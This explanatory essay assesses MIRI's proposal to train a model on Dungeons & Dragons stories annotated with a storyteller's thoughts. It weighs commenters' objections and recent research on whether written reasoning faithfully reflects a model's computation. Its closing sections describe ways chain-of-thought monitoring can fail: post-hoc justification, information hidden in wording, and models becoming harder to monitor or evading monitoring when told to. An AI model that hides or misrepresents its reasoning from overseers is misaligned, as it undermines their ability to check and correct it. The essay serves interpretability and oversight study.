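MIRI never reported training a model on the stories, so the experiment can only be assessed as a plan. The plan was tentative, and MIRI described the design as "our own initial idea". It wanted to retrain a large existing model such as GPT-3 or Google's T5. It guessed that a model would need to perform more like GPT-3 than GPT-2 to make real use of the thoughts. If it couldn't get such a model, it might train a smaller one of its own.

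### The two-mode training plan

The model would have two modes. In the first, it would read a recent stretch of the run and predict the DM's next thoughts. In the second, it would read the same stretch plus those thoughts and predict the next prompt, the story text that the player sees.

Let $h_t$ be the history before step $t$, or as much of it as fits in the model's input. Let $\tau_t$ be the thoughts that a human author wrote at that step, and $p_t$ the prompt that followed. Training would try to minimise two losses:

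$$L_{\text{thought}} = -\sum_t \log P_1(\tau_t \mid h_t)$$

$$L_{\text{prompt}} = -\sum_t \log P_2(p_t \mid h_t, \tau_t)$$

Here $P_1(\tau_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the first mode assigns to the author's actual thoughts, given the history. $P_2(p_t \mid h_t, \tau_t)$ is the probability that the second mode assigns to the author's actual prompt, given both the history and the thoughts. Each loss is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. Both losses measure only how well the model predicts what people wrote.

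In the finished game, with no author to supply the thoughts, the second mode would work from whatever the first had written.

### Two signs of success

MIRI thought the stories might become more coherent, but its main goal was "some qualitative access to the system's internals". It gave two examples of such access. An untrained observer who read the thoughts might accurately predict the next developments in the story, and sometimes answer questions about why things had happened. An operator who disliked the story could edit the thoughts to change it "in a controllable way".

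The observer test needs a baseline, which MIRI didn't mention. People can often guess what comes next from the story alone, so the test should measure how much reading the thoughts improves their guesses. Mayne and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, using language models as the observers. Reading a model's explanations of its own behaviour made the observers' predictions 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurate. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that were otherwise wrong. The researchers found that reasoning traces also improved predictions.

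Even a perfect score would not show that the story came from the thoughts, because both depend on the same history. If zombies have just broken into the dining hall, a model could predict that a DM would plan a fight and, separately, that the story would describe one. The observer would be right about the fight even if the thoughts had no effect on the story.

### Unrelated mechanisms

The main objection on LessWrong was that the experiment would not show how a model thinks. A commenter wrote that the AI's predictions of human thoughts would reveal nothing relevant about how it predicted the story, since it could do the two "through unrelated mechanisms". The commenter contrasted the plan with proposals from Ought, a research organisation that split problems into smaller ones, in which the intermediate thoughts are used to solve the problem. The commenter said that MIRI's model would predict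 such thoughts without anyone checking that they were relevant.

Minimising the prompt loss does give the second mode some reason to use the thoughts. Suppose that, from the history alone, it would give a probability of 1 in 50 to Lior's remark that Morven is a fire mage. After reading the thoughts that introduce Morven, it gives the remark a probability of 1 in 2. With natural logarithms, the loss on that remark falls from 3.9 to 0.7. The numbers are invented, but a model that ignored the thoughts would miss this saving. On average, the most it can save is

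$$I(p;\tau \mid h) = H(p \mid h) - H(p \mid h, \tau)$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about the prompt that remains after reading whatever stands behind the bar. The saving is large if the thoughts contain something that the history doesn't. MIRI's method of having different people write the thoughts and the prompt would probably have increased it, because the second author needed the information too. But if an earlier step has already established that Morven is a fire mage, repeating it in the thoughts saves almost nothing, and the model can ignore the repetition at no cost.

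So the objection is too strong as a claim about the second mode, at least where the thoughts are informative. It is much harder to answer for the first mode, which learns which thoughts a human DM would write and could do so without planning anything. The prompt loss doesn't help, because the thoughts in the training data are fixed human text. Training on them teaches the second mode to read thoughts, but it doesn't teach the first to write thoughts that the second will need.

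The thoughts could also be incomplete. If the second mode had learned that roommates in horror stories tend to die, it could kill Lior even if no thought mentioned it. Another commenter asked whether researchers would learn anything about either model's internal state if one wrote the thoughts and another wrote the prompts. They would learn something about what the second model did with its input, but very little about how the first chose what to write.

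### Does it help that the thoughts come first?

One reply to the objection was that the order matters, because the model generates the story conditional on any thought that precedes it. This is correct, and the second loss conditions on $\tau_t$ for that reason, but the model may still make little use of the thought.

A model's answer may also be more or less settled before it writes any reasoning. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by stopping a model at each step of its reasoning and letting it continue 50 times from there. They counted a step as mattering if it changed the probability of reaching the model's original final answer by more than 10 percentage points. When they asked a small model to judge who was in the wrong in a set of anecdotes, 58% of its responses had at least one step that mattered, but only 15% did when the question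 included a hint about the answer. The model still wrote its reasoning first, but the hint had usually made the answer nearly certain already.

This measure gives a step a score of zero if the model would have written an equivalent step every time, even if the answer depends on that step. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the text has no effect on the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) provides related evidence that steps after a certain point in a reasoning trace have little effect on the final answer.

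MIRI's design had a more basic weakness, since the second mode could read the history as well as the thoughts. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which is about models that reason in writing before they act, sets a stricter condition. The action should come "*through* the trace rather than alongside it", so that what the model observes can affect the action only through the written steps. To meet that condition, MIRI would have had to show the second mode only the thoughts. The thoughts would then have had to restate everything the next prompt needed, including the tone of the story and what Lior had just said. That would make them longer and duller to write, but a reader could be much more confident that nothing important had influenced the prompt without appearing in them.

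### What an edited thought can show

Soares's other test was to edit the thoughts. When one commenter worried that readers would mistake the thoughts for a map of the model's calculations, another pointed to this test as the safeguard. It is the better of the two tests because if an operator makes Morven a healer in the thoughts and Lior stops worrying about fire, the model must have used that thought or something derived from it.

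One changed story would prove little, though, because a language model usually samples its words at random and may write something different each time. The operator would need many continuations from both versions, and a control. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) describes a suitable design for problems that a program can solve exactly. The researchers change one intermediate value and calculate in advance what the new answer should be. They also make a placebo edit, which keeps the same meaning and so shouldn't change the answer. In MIRI's story, the placebo edit might say that Morven "practises fire magic". If Lior's reaction changed as much after that edit as after turning Morven into a healer, the operator would have little control over the story.

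Fiction makes the prediction harder because no program can calculate what Lior should say about a healer. Someone would have to write down what counts as a sensible change before seeing the results, or nearly any coherent story could pass.

An edit that changes the answer can also make a model seem to use its written reasoning more than it does when nobody interferes. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested this with two small models. They gave the models lists of made-up facts and asked questions that required chaining two to six of them. The models wrote down each intermediate name before answering. In the ordinary editing test, they replaced one of these names, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The larger model then gave the answer that followed from the new name 88.2% of the time.

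For a second test, they left the written name alone and replaced the network's internal activity at that point with activity from a run in which the model had written the other name. The answer now changed as predicted in 76.9% of cases. The same intervention at random places in the text changed the answer in about 11% of cases, and replacing the activity for the original fact in the question changed it in 83%. So most of the written steps did influence the answer, but the editing test overstated how many. One possible reason is that a model uses an altered name in its text even if it would otherwise have got the information some other way. The internal test may understate the number, since the original name was still in the text.

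The difference was largest on the easiest questions, at about 20 percentage points for chains of two facts. The smaller model did worse, and only 30% of its steps passed the internal test on chains of six facts. Looking up made-up names is very different from telling a story, so the percentages may not transfer, but MIRI's test would have the same problem. If a model follows an edited thought, that shows it can follow written directions, which is useful for controlling a story, but not that it wrote the original thought for the reason a reader would suppose.

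### A hundred long stories

The plan also depended on having enough data. MIRI guessed that it would need about 100 runs, or 30 million words, though it might first test with fewer or shorter ones. MIRI said it wanted such long runs mainly because they were easier to write per step.

The next reason was that MIRI expected this kind of transparency to matter strategically only if other developers found it useful enough to copy, and it worried that Circuits-style research offered them too little immediate reward. Players lacked a game that stayed coherent for hours. MIRI hoped that an AI could learn to write its own notes from the authors' bracketed ones. It did not want the dataset to be limited by the short attention span of 2021 models.

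MIRI's last reason was that the AI it feared would be able to think about a whole book. MIRI was not sure that the important phenomena would appear in a model that could handle only a page. It also expected the more capable AI to learn more easily from 100 big examples, where a weaker model might need 10,000 small ones.

The EleutherAI researcher disagreed with most of this. Engineers would have to cut each run of about 400,000 tokens into nearly 200 pieces to fit the models of the time. In the researcher's experience, models learned more from many short examples than from a few long ones of the same total length, because the short ones were more varied. The researcher also doubted that lessons from *Dungeons & Dragons* would generalise, and thought a "multi-year million-dollar effort" was poorly designed as a pilot.

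The researcher was probably right about a 2021 model, because a hundred stories contain only a hundred premises, however long they are. But if MIRI had fed the bracketed notes back in, long runs, unlike short ones, would have made those notes the model's only source of facts from much earlier steps, since it couldn't have reread the original passage. The editing test would have been most convincing for the thoughts that carried those facts.

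MIRI's planned dataset of 30 million words may have been too small. Another commenter had trained GPT-J, an openly available model with about 6 billion parameters, on a dataset roughly four times as large, made up of posts from the blogging site Tumblr, and had not yet reached diminishing returns. The model still sometimes misunderstood Tumblr slang and the structure of conversations. The commenter added that a model needs little data before it seems to have learned the task, but may need several orders of magnitude more before it stops improving. In between, it tends to fail at random some of the time, which makes its quality hard to judge at a glance. MIRI's model might therefore have followed its thoughts in an impressive demonstration and ignored them a few steps later.

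Others suggested spending less at first. One commenter's team had inserted information such as titles and web addresses, set off by special markers, at random places in a model's training text. They could then get the model's estimate, at any point, of how likely a passage was to come from *The New York Times* rather than the forum 4chan. This "sort of" worked, and worked better in larger models, but the results weren't stunning. The commenter recommended starting with cheap tags like these and then trying a small number of short annotated passages, because the benefits of fine-tuning typically grow with something like the logarithm of the dataset's size. If so, going from 10 runs to 100 would help about as much as going from 1 to 10, and a small trial would have given MIRI a good idea of what to expect before it paid for the full dataset.

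### Written reasoning without the dataset

Researchers soon found cheaper ways to make models write out their reasoning. In *Show Your Work*, from November 2021, Nye and colleagues trained models to write intermediate steps on a "scratchpad" when adding long numbers or working out what a computer program would do. A computer can generate any number of such examples. A commenter on MIRI's post had similarly suggested a trial on simple problems, such as long division, before anyone wrote thousands of pages of fiction.

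In January 2022, Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which needed no extra training. They put a few worked examples in a model's input, and large enough models then wrote out their own steps and did better on reasoning problems.

Neither paper answered MIRI's question, because a better answer doesn't show that the written steps reflect how the model reached it. But both showed that researchers could start studying the question without commissioning fiction.

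Today's reasoning models get much longer training in writing out their reasoning before they answer. Developers mostly use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to good results. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model whose training rewarded correct answers and the right output format but did not directly assess the content of the reasoning. Three years after the announcement, a commenter congratulated Soares on his guess that visible thoughts could make models more capable, but did not think the new models came from training on annotated stories.

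Training on MIRI's data would have produced readable thoughts, because people wrote the examples, but nothing would have made those thoughts useful to the model. Reinforcement learning instead favours reasoning that helps the model reach the right answer, even if a person can't follow it or its steps are invalid.

### What a reader can learn from it now

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why written reasoning might still be informative. A model may tend to reason in writing even when it doesn't need to, and hard tasks may require it to. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, each token passes through a fixed number of layers. A calculation that needs more successive steps than those layers allow has to go through the written text, which serves as working memory. People can usually read this text because the model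 first learned language from human writing, though some of the relevant reasoning may be missing from it.

By this argument, storytelling was a rather poor task for showing how a model thinks. GPT-3 could already write a fluent 50-word reply without visible thoughts, so for most steps MIRI would have been relying on the model's habit of writing them out. Keeping track of what each character knows over hundreds of steps is harder, and the model might have needed written thoughts for that.

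Even when some of the reasoning is necessary, a reader may not be able to tell which parts. Du and colleagues describe two steps from one solution to a geometry problem that look equally important. In both, the model wondered whether it had made a mistake. The first changed nothing, while the second raised the chance of reaching the final answer from 52% to 94%. The researchers then trained other models to use the text alone to pick out the steps that mattered. On problems like those in training, 55% to 60% of these models' most confident choices were correct when the solution's answer was wrong, but only 8% to 16% were correct when it was right. The steps that matter may be easier to find when the answer is wrong because the model often seems to invent wrong answers at the end. These were small models solving maths problems, and human readers might do better or worse.

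*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways readable reasoning can mislead. The model may be justifying an answer it had already settled on. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing, while the words describe something else. Or the exact wording may carry information that an ordinary reader can't see. MIRI's two tests would have missed much of this. An editing test can help with the second problem, but researchers look for the first by checking whether the model mentions a hint it used, and for the third by rewording the text to see if performance drops.

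Results for the newest models are mixed. In those that Davies and Bearman reviewed up to mid-October 2026, Anthropic still found unfaithful reasoning in its models, though less in the more powerful ones. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models but still wrote legible and informative reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor, and the model could also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. OpenAI had seen no evidence that the model hid reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and its concerns were based largely on tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring.
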